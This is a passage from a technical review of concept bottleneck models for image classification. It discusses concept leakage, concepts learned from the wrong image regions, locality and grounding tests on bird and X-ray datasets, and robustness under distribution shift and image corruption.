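People expect a score to carry some extra information. If a photograph is blurred, a score of 0.6 for "black wing" reflects how clearly the wing is visible as well as whether it is black. This is harmless if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the birds with a score of 0.6 have black wings. The score of 0.8 for species B fails this test, because all the birds that receive it have black wings. A code that used closer scores, such as 0.999 and 0.99, would be almost impossible to detect this way.

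When a concept's score also encodes other information, it misleads people about the model's reasons. A user can still tell from the "black wing" score whether the wing is black. But if she looks at how much that score contributed to the total for a species, she will credit the wing with information that came from elsewhere. If she corrects the score, she will expect to change only the information about the wing, but she will erase the other information too.

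Information in a separate, unnamed score does not give any concept a false meaning, but it misleads people if the explanation leaves it out, because the named concepts then seem to account for the whole answer. Developers can avoid this by reporting how the model's answer changes without the unnamed scores, as the side-channel design allows. The model's users also need evidence that correcting a few concepts is safe.

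Information that the label predictor ignores, such as the orientation of a scene, does not distort the current explanation, but it can matter if someone later trains a new label predictor on the same scores.

None of these distinctions depends on whether the extra information is a good reason for the answer. An unnamed score could encode the shape of a beak that nobody labelled, or the water behind a seabird. Either would raise accuracy on ordinary test images and could meet the conditions for benign leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but sets the problem aside because it affects all neural networks. It cannot be set aside when a model has to be right for the right reasons, because nobody can see or correct a shortcut by name if it is in an unnamed score.

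## Are labelled concepts detected from the right evidence?

A concept score can match its label without depending on the property that the label names. Suppose a CBM for fruit has the concepts "red" and "round". Each is present in half of the training images, and in 95% of them the two are both present or both absent. A "round" detector that uses only colour then has a concept accuracy of 95%.

| Image | Share in training | Share if independent | Colour-only detector of "round" |
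|---|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 47.5% | 25% | Right |
| Neither | 47.5% | 25% | Right |
| Red, not round | 2.5% | 25% | Wrong |
| Round, not red | 2.5% | 25% | Wrong |

On images where the two concepts are balanced and independent, the detector's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. As with other shortcuts, ordinary test images would not reveal the problem. A detector that used shape would score 100% on both sets, but only one training image in 20 gives a reason to prefer it.

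This problem differs from leakage because a colour-based score for "round" measures colour instead of shape, so rounding it to zero or one would not help.

### Wings all over the bird

Margeloiu and colleagues found early signs of the problem in saliency maps of bird CBMs. The score for "wing pattern" drew on the whole bird, and none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg for "leg color". Both jointly and independently trained models showed this. An independent model's concept extractor is trained without the task loss, so pressure to predict the species cannot be the whole explanation.

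Researchers have cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models. A more direct check is to change the image and see whether the concept's score changes. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their model still gave high scores to concepts describing the bill's colour, length and shape. Two of these scores stayed high even when the whole head was missing.

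### Concepts that occur together

Heidemann and colleagues suspected that the model was using correlated concepts as substitutes. They tested this on CUB by taking pairs of concepts and splitting the test images into those with both concepts or neither, and those with exactly one. The colour-only detector of "round" would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. A detector that used the right evidence should do about equally well on both groups.

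For strongly correlated pairs, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, accuracy was lower on images with exactly one of the concepts. For pairs that rarely occur together, accuracy was higher on those images. The difference was largest for correlations close to 1 or −1.

The same test hardly worked on a collection of German traffic signs because only 18 of the 903 concept pairs had enough images of each kind. In one of these pairs, the digits 1 and 2, erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed either digit's score, whereas erasing the 2 changed both. The results varied so much between training runs that some models may have used neither digit.

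Researchers cannot vary a correlation in real photographs and keep everything else the same, so Heidemann and colleagues generated images of simple 3D shapes. They trained models to detect six shapes, then tested them on images where the shapes appeared independently. In one experiment they varied the correlation between a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The models always recognised the torus, but their accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, which is also the correlation between "red" and "round" in the fruit example.

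With less training data, accuracy on the icosphere dropped at lower correlations, which suggests that the number of exceptions matters as well as their share. At a correlation of 0.89 with half the data, removing the shape, checking the saliency map and separating out the images with only one of the two shapes all revealed a problem that did not show up on a test set with the same correlation.

When two shapes always appeared together, accuracy depended on the pair. When the torus was paired with the icosphere, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. When the cube was paired with the sphere, it was 66.1% for the cube and 78.4% for the sphere. Pairing could also lower accuracy on other concepts. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share features that the network had failed to learn.

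Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21 percentage points in that case, but did not reliably help the correlated pair. Giving more weight to images with exactly one of the two shapes helped more. At a correlation of 0.94 between the icosphere and the torus, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. This weighting requires at least a few images with only one of the two shapes, and real datasets usually contain many correlated pairs.

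### Three tests of locality

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define the local region of a concept as a smallest set of input features that fully determines whether it is present. For "red fruit" this might be the pixels that show the fruit. A concept extractor respects locality if it uses only that region. They propose three tests, in which g(x)ⱼ is the score for concept j on image x:

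- **Locality leakage** is the largest possible change in the score, |g(x′)ⱼ − g(x)ⱼ|, when an attacker may alter anything outside the region. Despite its name, it does not measure information leakage.
- **Locality intervention** is the largest difference between the score for x and the score for any other image in the dataset with the same label for concept j.
- **Locality masking** compares two changes in the score, one from covering the concept's own region and one from covering the region of an unrelated concept. Only the first should be large.

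The researchers first used artificial images in which each position held a square or a triangle, independently of the others, so no concept could be predicted from another. Every model had perfect concept accuracy. Attacks outside a concept's region still changed its score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

Such attacks can produce images that no camera would take. A seven-layer network did much better on the masking test, where its score changed by 0.50 when the researchers covered the relevant shape and by 0.05 when they covered a different one. The attacks therefore show that a score can depend on the wrong region, but not that it does on ordinary images.

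In the intervention test, models trained on more combinations of concepts had steadier scores, which fits the findings on correlation. However, the test measures locality only loosely, because the two images it compares can also differ inside the region. An ordinary mistake about the concept therefore counts as a failure of locality.

The masking test used CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with concepts such as "bowl" and "spoon". It included two variants of the CBM. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept as a list of numbers, and the probabilistic CBM uses a distribution over such lists. The table gives the average change in a concept score.

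| Dataset | Model | Own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

In the bird images, covering the relevant part had almost the same effect as covering an unrelated one. A model could still predict the colour of a tail it could not see, probably from the body or head. Raman and colleagues recommend the two variants as possible improvements, partly because attacks changed their scores less on the artificial images. The bird results do not support this recommendation, because a score that hardly changes when the relevant part is covered is not based on that part.

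#### A theorem about correlated concepts

Raman and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why correlated concepts cause trouble. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, concept j. It can use rules of the form "if concept i has value r, predict value q for concept j". Suppose there are s such rules, each of which is right with probability at least 1 − α when it applies, and each of which applies to at least a fraction β of images. The theorem states that some predictor that uses only the known concepts has an error of at most

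ε ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The predictor goes through the rules in order and follows the first that applies. The term α accounts for mistakes in the rules, and (1 − β)ˢ accounts for images to which no rule applies. The fruit example has two rules, "if red, predict round" and "if not red, predict not round". With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 2, the bound is 0.30. The actual error is only 0.05, because one of the rules always applies.

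The proof multiplies probabilities as if the known concepts were independent, and the bound can fail if they are not. Suppose ten known concepts always appear together, in half of the images. Concept j is present in all of those images and in a random half of the others. Each of the ten provides a perfect rule for predicting that j is present, so α = 0, β = 0.5 and s = 10, and the bound is about 0.001. But when the ten concepts are absent, they give no information about j, so no predictor that uses only them can have an error below 0.25.

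Since bird attributes are correlated, the formula is a poor guide to error rates on CUB. Even without the formula, if two concepts agree in 95% of images, a model can predict one from the other with an error of 5% and never use the image region that shows the predicted concept.

### Checking scores against marked body parts

The body parts marked in the CUB photographs make it possible to check many concepts at once. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a benchmark. For each concept present in an image, they find the peak of its saliency map, draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels around it, and check whether the marked part lies inside. Their concept trustworthiness score is

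S = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x in I_c} 1[the part for concept c lies inside the box],

where C is the number of concepts and I_c is the set of images that contain concept c. They used only concepts tied to a body part, and cropped the photographs so that the birds were all about the same size.

Across eight image networks, ordinary CBMs scored between 11.7% and 26.2%, although they identified 77–82% of the birds correctly. In one example, the map for "grey forehead" peaked on the underside of the bird. Removing the head lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

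Huang and colleagues suspect that this happens because an ordinary extractor averages its features over the whole image before scoring the concepts. They replaced the averaging with part-prototypes, each responding to its best match at a single place. Extra training terms kept the network's internal grid lined up with the image and encouraged concepts about the same body part to use the same place. The trustworthiness score rose to between 42.4% and 70.5%, with no loss of task accuracy. Training used information about which concepts describe the same part, but not the marked positions.

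The comparison is not entirely even, because the new model's maps came from its prototypes and the older models' came from a separate saliency method. But in a test that doesn't need maps, covering the relevant part also reduced concept accuracy more in the full model than in a version without the extra training terms.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a concept's saliency fell inside the marked region. For an ordinary CBM on CUB, the share was 28%, 65% or 22%, depending on which of three saliency methods was used, so the exact figures are not very informative. But on two other collections with outlines of object parts, the share was low with every method. None of the six kinds of CBM exceeded 23% on one collection or 10% on the other, while concept accuracy was mostly between 96% and 99%. The parts in these collections are often small, so even a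 slightly blurred saliency map can spill over their edges.

Training on marked regions seems to help more than changing the network alone. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) introduces a CBM trained this way and reports that the model's concepts matched the regions better than those of the strongest competing model on all six datasets tested, by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. For parts that covered less than 1% of the image, the model found the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8–52.1% for three competing models. Most datasets lack marked regions, so someone would have to add them.

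### When ordinary labels are enough

Many of these failures come from CUB, where concepts are correlated and the usual labels are class-level. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether an unmodified CBM would do better with different data. They generated images of three playing cards, with each card as a concept and the type of poker hand as the class. In one version, any three of the 52 cards could appear together, while in a class-level version, each type of hand always had the same three cards.

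They then used a saliency method to measure what share of the positive evidence for a card lay on that card rather than the other two. If a model used all three cards equally, the share would be about 33%. With random combinations, it was 70–80% for most cards. For a network trained without concept labels, it was only 30–40%.

In the class-level version, most of the scores depended on the wrong cards. The two of hearts and the four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, always together, so the labels could not be used to tell them apart. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand, with different cards alongside it in each, and its score depended mainly on the right card. Concept accuracy did not reveal the reliance on wrong cards, since it was 99.99% in the class-level version and 99.93% with random cards.

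The results were less clear on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with instance-level labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Even for the best concepts, less than 40% of the evidence fell inside the regions radiologists had outlined. Furby and colleagues also made class-level versions of the dataset by keeping only the images with the most common combinations of concepts. Models trained on these versions highlighted nearly the same area for every concept.

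For a few concepts, such as "lung opacity", the class-level models still matched the outlines better. Furby and colleagues explain that a model that relies on the same image area for every concept will score well on any concept located there. The class-level datasets were also much smaller, one with only 636 images, so the labels may not explain all of the difference between the models.

They recommend avoiding unintended correlations between concepts and labelling a concept as present only if it is visible in the image. Instance-level labels make both easier, but class-level labels can sometimes work, as the four of clubs shows.

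### What the bird labels can support

CUB, as researchers normally use it, follows neither recommendation. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examined the consequences. It first compared the class-level labels for the usual 112 concepts with the workers' original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that the workers were most certain of, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%.

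The workers' labels differ from the class-level labels for several reasons. Class-level labels ignore whether a part is visible, and the majority vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. The workers also made mistakes, such as labelling the tail in a photograph that shows only the head. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported a concept that the class-level label marks as absent.

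A detector that relied on what is visible should therefore match the class-level labels about 82% of the time, but the CBMs in the audit matched them about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such high accuracy is possible only if a model predicts what is typical of the species. This is a little too strong, since a detector that made fewer mistakes than the workers could also exceed 82%, although it still could not detect hidden parts, such as a leg behind a branch. Because each species has its own combination of class-level labels, a model that recognised the species first could get all 112 concepts right without checking the image for any of them.

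Saralajew and colleagues also tested how well the concepts alone can identify a bird. They trained several classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, and the best identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while CBMs often exceed 70%. They treat 37.5% as the centre of a rough range rather than a strict limit, because the yes-or-no labels contain errors and can't record degrees of a property that a photograph may show. Class-level labels would be useless for this test because they identify every species exactly.

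### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A model can exceed this range if its answer bypasses the concept scores, or if the scores contain information about the species that does not come from the visible concepts. To test for a bypass, Saralajew and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier, to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone.

| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
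|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM | Instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

The CEM was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the probe trained on its scores. A probe trained on its internal vectors recovered nearly all of that difference, so the vectors contained information that the scores lacked. The CBM's gap was smaller and could simply be due to the different way its label predictor was trained.

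With class-level labels, rounding the scores made almost no difference, so most of the information about the species was in the yes-or-no predictions rather than in small differences between scores. Allowing only zeros and ones through the bottleneck, which is a remedy for leakage, would not remove this information.

To find out how this information enters the scores, the researchers varied the design of the concept extractor. The most important factor was the receptive field, the area of the image that can affect a single feature. It covers most or all of the photograph in ResNet50, a standard image network, but only a small square patch in a BagNet. Each extractor in the table learned from class-level labels and had separate features for each concept. A probe then predicted the species from the extractor's scores.

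| Receptive field | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and task | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Limiting each score to a 33-pixel patch removed much of the information about the species and brought the probe's result close to the 37.5% reference. Adding the task loss restored some of that information and made the concepts much less accurate. With instance-level labels, 33-pixel patches and no task loss, the probe reached only 25.2%.

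Other design choices mattered less or had unclear effects. Making all the concepts share features lowered both accuracies, so sharing did not provide extra information in this design. In an ordinary CBM, a score also depends on the overall size of the features, and removing this effect cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% in a separate experiment. The comparison of receptive fields does not measure that effect, because every model in it had scores that ignore size.

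Saralajew and colleagues do not present the results as an exact causal breakdown. They did not test every combination of design choices, and replacing one network with another can change more than the receptive field. The fall in concept accuracy also calls for caution. A patch of 9 pixels is too small to show the shape of a wing, so part of the drop from 72% to 16% must come from the network failing to detect real concepts. The audit also covers only one dataset.

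### The head as a substitute for the rest

In the patch-based model, each concept score comes from the single patch with the highest value, so researchers can see where the evidence came from without a saliency map. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often this patch was within about 34 pixels of the marked body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They counted only concepts that were present and that the model predicted correctly.

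| Body part | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail mainly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the model can predict them all from a patch that identifies the species, such as the distinctive head. A small receptive field limits how much of the image can affect a concept's score, but the labels determine which part the model learns to use.

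Instance-level labels reduced this bias, but the model still rarely found the tail or legs. A stricter test compared the patch's distance to the correct part with its distance to another part that could have the same attribute, such as colour. The patch was closer to the correct part 56.9% of the time with instance-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%.

The researchers also blurred the relevant body part and measured how far the concept score fell. In the patch-based model with class-level labels, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the score fell by an average of 0.437, 0.355 more than when they blurred random areas. It fell by 0.755 for concepts about the head, but by only 0.135 for other concepts.

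In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, concept scores fell by an average of 0.034, but the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. CBMs that use no human concept labels can behave similarly. According to Saralajew and colleagues, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) found that the scores of such models kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

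Poor grounding should also make corrections less reliable, as leakage can, but the audit did not test whether it does. If "curved beak" tracks the species instead of the beak, the label predictor will treat a correction about the beak as evidence about the species.

### When is context legitimate evidence?

People use context too. A birdwatcher who sees a duck on the water can infer the colour of its legs from its species. A concept extractor that does the same uses real evidence, and class-level labels reward it for doing so. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that hidden tails in the CUB photographs may be one reason their models infer tail colour from the chest. They still consider this a fault, because the score then reflects correlations instead of the concept. Saralajew and colleagues ask instead whether the model uses the evidence that its user expects.

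Bayes' rule shows how much influence context should have. Suppose a bird's head identifies a species in which 95% of birds have red legs. If the legs are hidden, 0.95 is the right score for "red legs". If the legs then come into view and look grey, and that appearance is 1,000 times as likely for grey legs as for red ones, the odds in favour of red fall from 19:1 to 19:1,000, a probability of about 0.02. A score that uses context properly must therefore change when the part itself gives clear evidence.

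Covering a body part cannot show whether a concept's score is based on the right evidence, because a score that stays high may reflect a sound inference that the part is there but hidden. A better test uses images in which the context wrongly predicts whether the part is present. Photographs with only one of two correlated concepts, which Heidemann and colleagues tested separately, provide this mismatch naturally.

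Alshami and colleagues used a more demanding test called SUB, which consists of synthetic bird images with one attribute replaced by another. The six kinds of concept bottleneck model they tested detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases on average, worse than chance. The models correctly classified the old attribute as absent in 50–61% of cases. Synthetic images may be harder for models in other ways, but these results suggest that the models often rely more on context than on the visible part.

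Context can therefore justify a score if the part is hidden, the correlation still holds where people use the model, and the user knows that the score is an inference. If the part is visible, context does not justify a score computed without it. Concepts such as a bird's size or overall shape have no single part to check, so a model is not wrong to use the whole bird for them.

The user needs to know about the inference because it affects how she should weigh the explanation. If a model lists red legs, a white belly and a striped wing as reasons for choosing a species, she will probably count three observations, even if all three scores came from the bird's head and there was only one. Similarly, a "bone spur" score inferred from a narrowed joint adds nothing to what a radiologist already knows from the narrowing, and it will mislead her about a knee that has one sign without the other.

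Developers can at least separate inferred labels from observed ones on CUB, because the workers recorded when they could not see an attribute. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on instance-level labels, they gave labels for unseen attributes a tenth of the weight of labels the workers were certain about. The usual class-level labels omit this information, so a model trained on them cannot learn to distinguish a leg that is visibly red from one that is probably red.

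## Do concept labels help a model when conditions change?

A concept-based model can score "red legs" accurately from a bird's head as long as the head's appearance predicts the leg color. To find out whether a model relies on such a rule, researchers have to change the conditions between training and testing, which they call a distribution shift.

### Two things that can change

When conditions change, the concepts may look different. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, bone spurs may appear fainter, and the concept extractor may miss them. Or the concepts may look the same but stop implying the same answers. This would have happened with asthma if hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma home instead of giving them intensive care.

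If the concepts contain everything the image x reveals about the answer y, the probability of an answer splits into two parts:

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts c. The extractor estimates p(c | x), and the label predictor estimates p(y | c). A change in how concepts look damages the extractor's estimate, and a change in what they imply damages the label predictor's.

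Concept labels can guard only against failures of the concept extractor, and only if the labelled images vary enough to separate the concept from its usual surroundings. A label for "asthma" doesn't show what asthma implies for a patient's outcome under different treatment. The label predictor is reliable only if the relationship between the concept and the outcome is stable. That relationship is more likely to be stable for knee grades, because radiologists everywhere assign them from bone spurs and joint narrowing.

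### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether CBMs resist misleading backgrounds. They cut each bird out of its CUB photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species had its own type of place, so all black-billed cuckoos might appear on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos might appear in coffee shops instead. The table shows each kind of model's error rate in identifying species on this test, alongside the earlier results on ordinary photographs.

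| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The ordinary network was the most accurate on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where the CBMs' error was 13 to 15 percentage points lower. But the CBMs still misclassified about half the birds. Their concept error rose from about 3% on ordinary photographs to about 7% on TravelingBirds, or from about four wrong concepts per bird to about eight.

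Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to concepts that several species share. "Black wing" belongs to at least ten species, each with its own type of place, so no single place is a good substitute for it. Because the concept labels are the same for every image of a species, an extractor could still learn a list of the places that go with black wings. That list is harder to learn than a single place, which is all the extractor would need for a concept found in only one species. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

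The advantage was smaller in a similar test in Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023). They put birds on plain coloured backgrounds. Each species appeared on its own colour in about 80% of the training images but only 30% of the shifted test images. In a second test, models had to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, after training on data in which blond hair was correlated with being a woman.

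They also proposed a new model, coop-CBM, with two additional losses. One trains the extractor's features to predict the species directly, through an extra output that the final answer does not use. The other, called concept orthogonal loss, trains the extractor to produce similar features for two images that share a concept and unrelated features for two that differ on it. The table gives task accuracy.

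| Model | Birds, familiar colours | Birds, shifted colours | Faces, shifted hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.9% | 27.7% | 76.3% |
| Independent CBM | 81.1% | 30.9% | 76.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 81.2% | 30.8% | 76.1% |
| Joint CBM | 83.6% | 32.9% | 80.1% |
| Coop-CBM, both losses | 85.8% | 36.2% | 82.0% |

Ordinary CBMs gained 3 to 5 points over the network without concepts on the birds, and coop-CBM gained 8.5. The reported uncertainty for each shifted bird result was 2 to 3 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. On the faces, independent and sequential training did not help. Neither of the new losses requires a concept score to depend on the right part of the image. The first loss may encourage the extractor to recognise the species and infer the concepts from it.

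### Learning the concepts from other data

Concept labels should protect better if the extractor learns from images without the shortcut. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) worked out when known concepts can protect against a shortcut that nobody has identified. They assume that the shortcut doesn't affect the concepts, as when a different scanner leaves a patient's bone spurs unchanged, and that it adds nothing to the prediction once the concepts are known. Nobody can check either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is.

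A CBM that meets these conditions avoids the shortcut, but it also ignores useful evidence that nobody listed as a concept. Wang and colleagues mention a network that learned to recognise flare-ups of a chronic lung disease partly from a "saber sheath trachea", an abnormally narrow windpipe. Most doctors asked to list the relevant signs would name overinflated lungs but not the narrow windpipe.

Their simplest example has a known concept C, an unlisted concept U and a shortcut S. The true answer is C + U, and in training S always equals C. Every prediction of the form

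(1 − t)C + tS + U

therefore fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t. A method that favours small weights chooses t = 0.5. For a patient with C = 1 and U = 1, the right answer is 2, but if a new scanner changes S to 0, the model predicts 1.5. A CBM is unaffected by the scanner but cannot take account of U.

Wang and colleagues propose two kinds of "concept credible model" to recover U without S. The first, CCM RES, trains a CBM and then trains a second model to predict the CBM's errors. In the example, C has already explained everything that S could, so using S would not improve the second model's predictions. This fails if S is correlated with U, because S can then help predict the remaining error.

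The second, CCM EYE, trains on the known concepts and an ordinary network's features together, with the penalty

J = ‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²).

Here ‖θₓ‖₁ is the total size of the weights on the network's features, and ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights on the known concepts. Weight on a known concept adds less to the penalty. In the example, the penalty is about 3.08 with t = 0.5 and 2.41 with t = 0, so training moves the weight from S to C. It keeps the weight on U because the answer depends on U. The researchers use the strongest penalty that does not significantly reduce accuracy on held-out data with the same shortcut.

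They tested both on CUB, using the amount of noise in each photograph as the shortcut. The noise depended on the bird's concepts, so it helped predict the species in training but not in the clean test images.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Ordinary network's features plus concepts | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
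| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The CBM beat the ordinary network by 17 points on clean images, and the new models gained another 2 to 3 points. But the comparison favours the models with concepts, because their extractor was trained on images with noise unrelated to the species, whereas the ordinary network was trained only on the biased images. When the researchers biased the extractor's training images too, the new models kept their lead except at the most extreme setting.

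In a second test, models had to detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. All the methods became much less accurate when the researchers reversed the link between sex and disease, though CCM EYE did best. The "concepts" in this test were 2,048 internal features of a network trained to detect enlarged hearts, so the result is not evidence about concepts that people can name.

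In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten medical datasets, five of chest X-rays and five of skin images. In each dataset, a feature such as the patient's sex, age or hospital was associated with one diagnosis in training and the opposite diagnosis in testing. On the shifted data, their concept bottleneck model, KnoBo, was more accurate than fine-tuned image networks by an average of 41.8 percentage points for X-rays and 22.9 for skin images.

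These are the largest gains in any of the tests, but they did not come from human concept labels. KnoBo's extractor learned from a separate collection of images and accompanying texts, and a language model used the texts to label which concepts were present. The extra data may account for part of the gain. The confounds involved real differences between patients and hospitals, but completely reversing them is much harsher than most changes a hospital would see.

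### When the images get worse

Noise, blur and fog can damage the evidence for every concept at once. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou applied seven kinds of damage to the CUB photographs. The ordinary network had an average accuracy of 63.3%, the joint CBM 63.4%, and the independent and sequential CBMs about 62%. Coop-CBM with both losses scored 64.9%. It led the ordinary network by 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 points on undamaged photographs, so the new losses made it more accurate on birds in general but no more resistant to damage.

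Bottlenecks without human labels can do worse than a model with no bottleneck. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three CBMs that derive their concept scores from CLIP on images with ten kinds of damage. At the highest severity, average accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29% on CUB, and from 70–75% to 27–35% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object. A linear classifier that used the same CLIP features directly was more accurate than all three CBMs on both clean and damaged images.

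The explanations also changed. For every model and dataset, the highest-scoring concept was different in an average of at least 82% of the most severely damaged images. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a small disturbance can reorder thousands of concepts with similar scores. But some concepts were consistently less stable than others. Removing the least stable ones and retraining the label predictor raised accuracy on moderately damaged images by about 1 point on ImageNet and 2 to 10 points on CUB.

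Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, also found no consistent advantage for concept bottlenecks, this time on computer-generated images. Their CBM resisted deliberate attacks on the generator's general settings better than an ordinary network did, but it was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts. In some other tests, they counted any change of answer as instability, even after altering several of the bird's concepts, when a different answer may be correct.

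#### How errors add up

If an answer needs every concept to be right, a small drop in concept accuracy can cause many more wrong answers. Suppose a model predicts ten concepts and its errors on them are independent. With 95% accuracy on each concept, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With 85% accuracy, that falls to about 20%.

| Accuracy of each concept | All ten right | No more than two wrong |
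|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |
| 85% | 20% | 82% |

Many label predictors tolerate some concept errors, as the last column shows. If errors on TravelingBirds were independent and affected 7% of concepts, fewer than one photograph in 1,000 would have all 112 concepts right, yet the CBMs identified about half the birds. A weighted sum can give the right species despite a few wrong scores. Concept errors also tend to fall on the same difficult images, so more of the other images have none.

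Concept errors matter more in Sudoku. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a model decides whether a completed board is valid. It has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 rules hold. If the model gets each concept wrong independently with probability ε, its chance of rejecting a valid board is 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, which is about 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%.

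The researchers compared sharp images of boards with blurred ones, where the handwriting was hard to read. Each concept detector was only a few percentage points less accurate on the blurred boards, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. The CBM handled 80% of the sharp boards and 59% of the blurred ones. A network without concepts handled less than 5% of either, probably because it had to learn all the rules at once from valid and invalid boards. The bottleneck therefore helped a great deal with the task, although its advantage shrank as the images got worse.

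### Correcting concepts in damaged images

A radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in a noisy X-ray that the concept extractor scores wrongly. In a simple CBM, her correction replaces the extractor's score with a fixed value. Once she has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input as it would for a clear image, so the noise no longer affects its prediction.

This does not hold for models that pass extra information around the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that CEMs were much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones even after someone had corrected every concept. A CEM's list of numbers for each concept also contains other details of the image, which remain after the correction. Noise distorts these details, so they reduce accuracy on unfamiliar images, although they help on familiar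 ones.

A MixCEM represents each concept as a fixed list of numbers plus an adjustment computed from the image. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 − H(p), where p is the concept's probability and H(p) measures its uncertainty from 0 to 1. At p = 0.99, about 92% of the adjustment remains, and at p = 0.5 none does. A GlanceNet rejects unfamiliar images, whereas a MixCEM still gives an answer but relies less on details that noise may have distorted.

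With only a quarter of the bird concepts and noise in 5% of the pixels, a MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for a CEM. Both scored about 74% on clean images, so the design prevented only a small part of the loss in accuracy. Corrections helped MixCEMs more than they helped the other models with extra information, but did not always bring accuracy back to its level on clean images. An expert cannot correct a concept if the image is too damaged for her to recognise it.

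### When concepts stop implying the same answer

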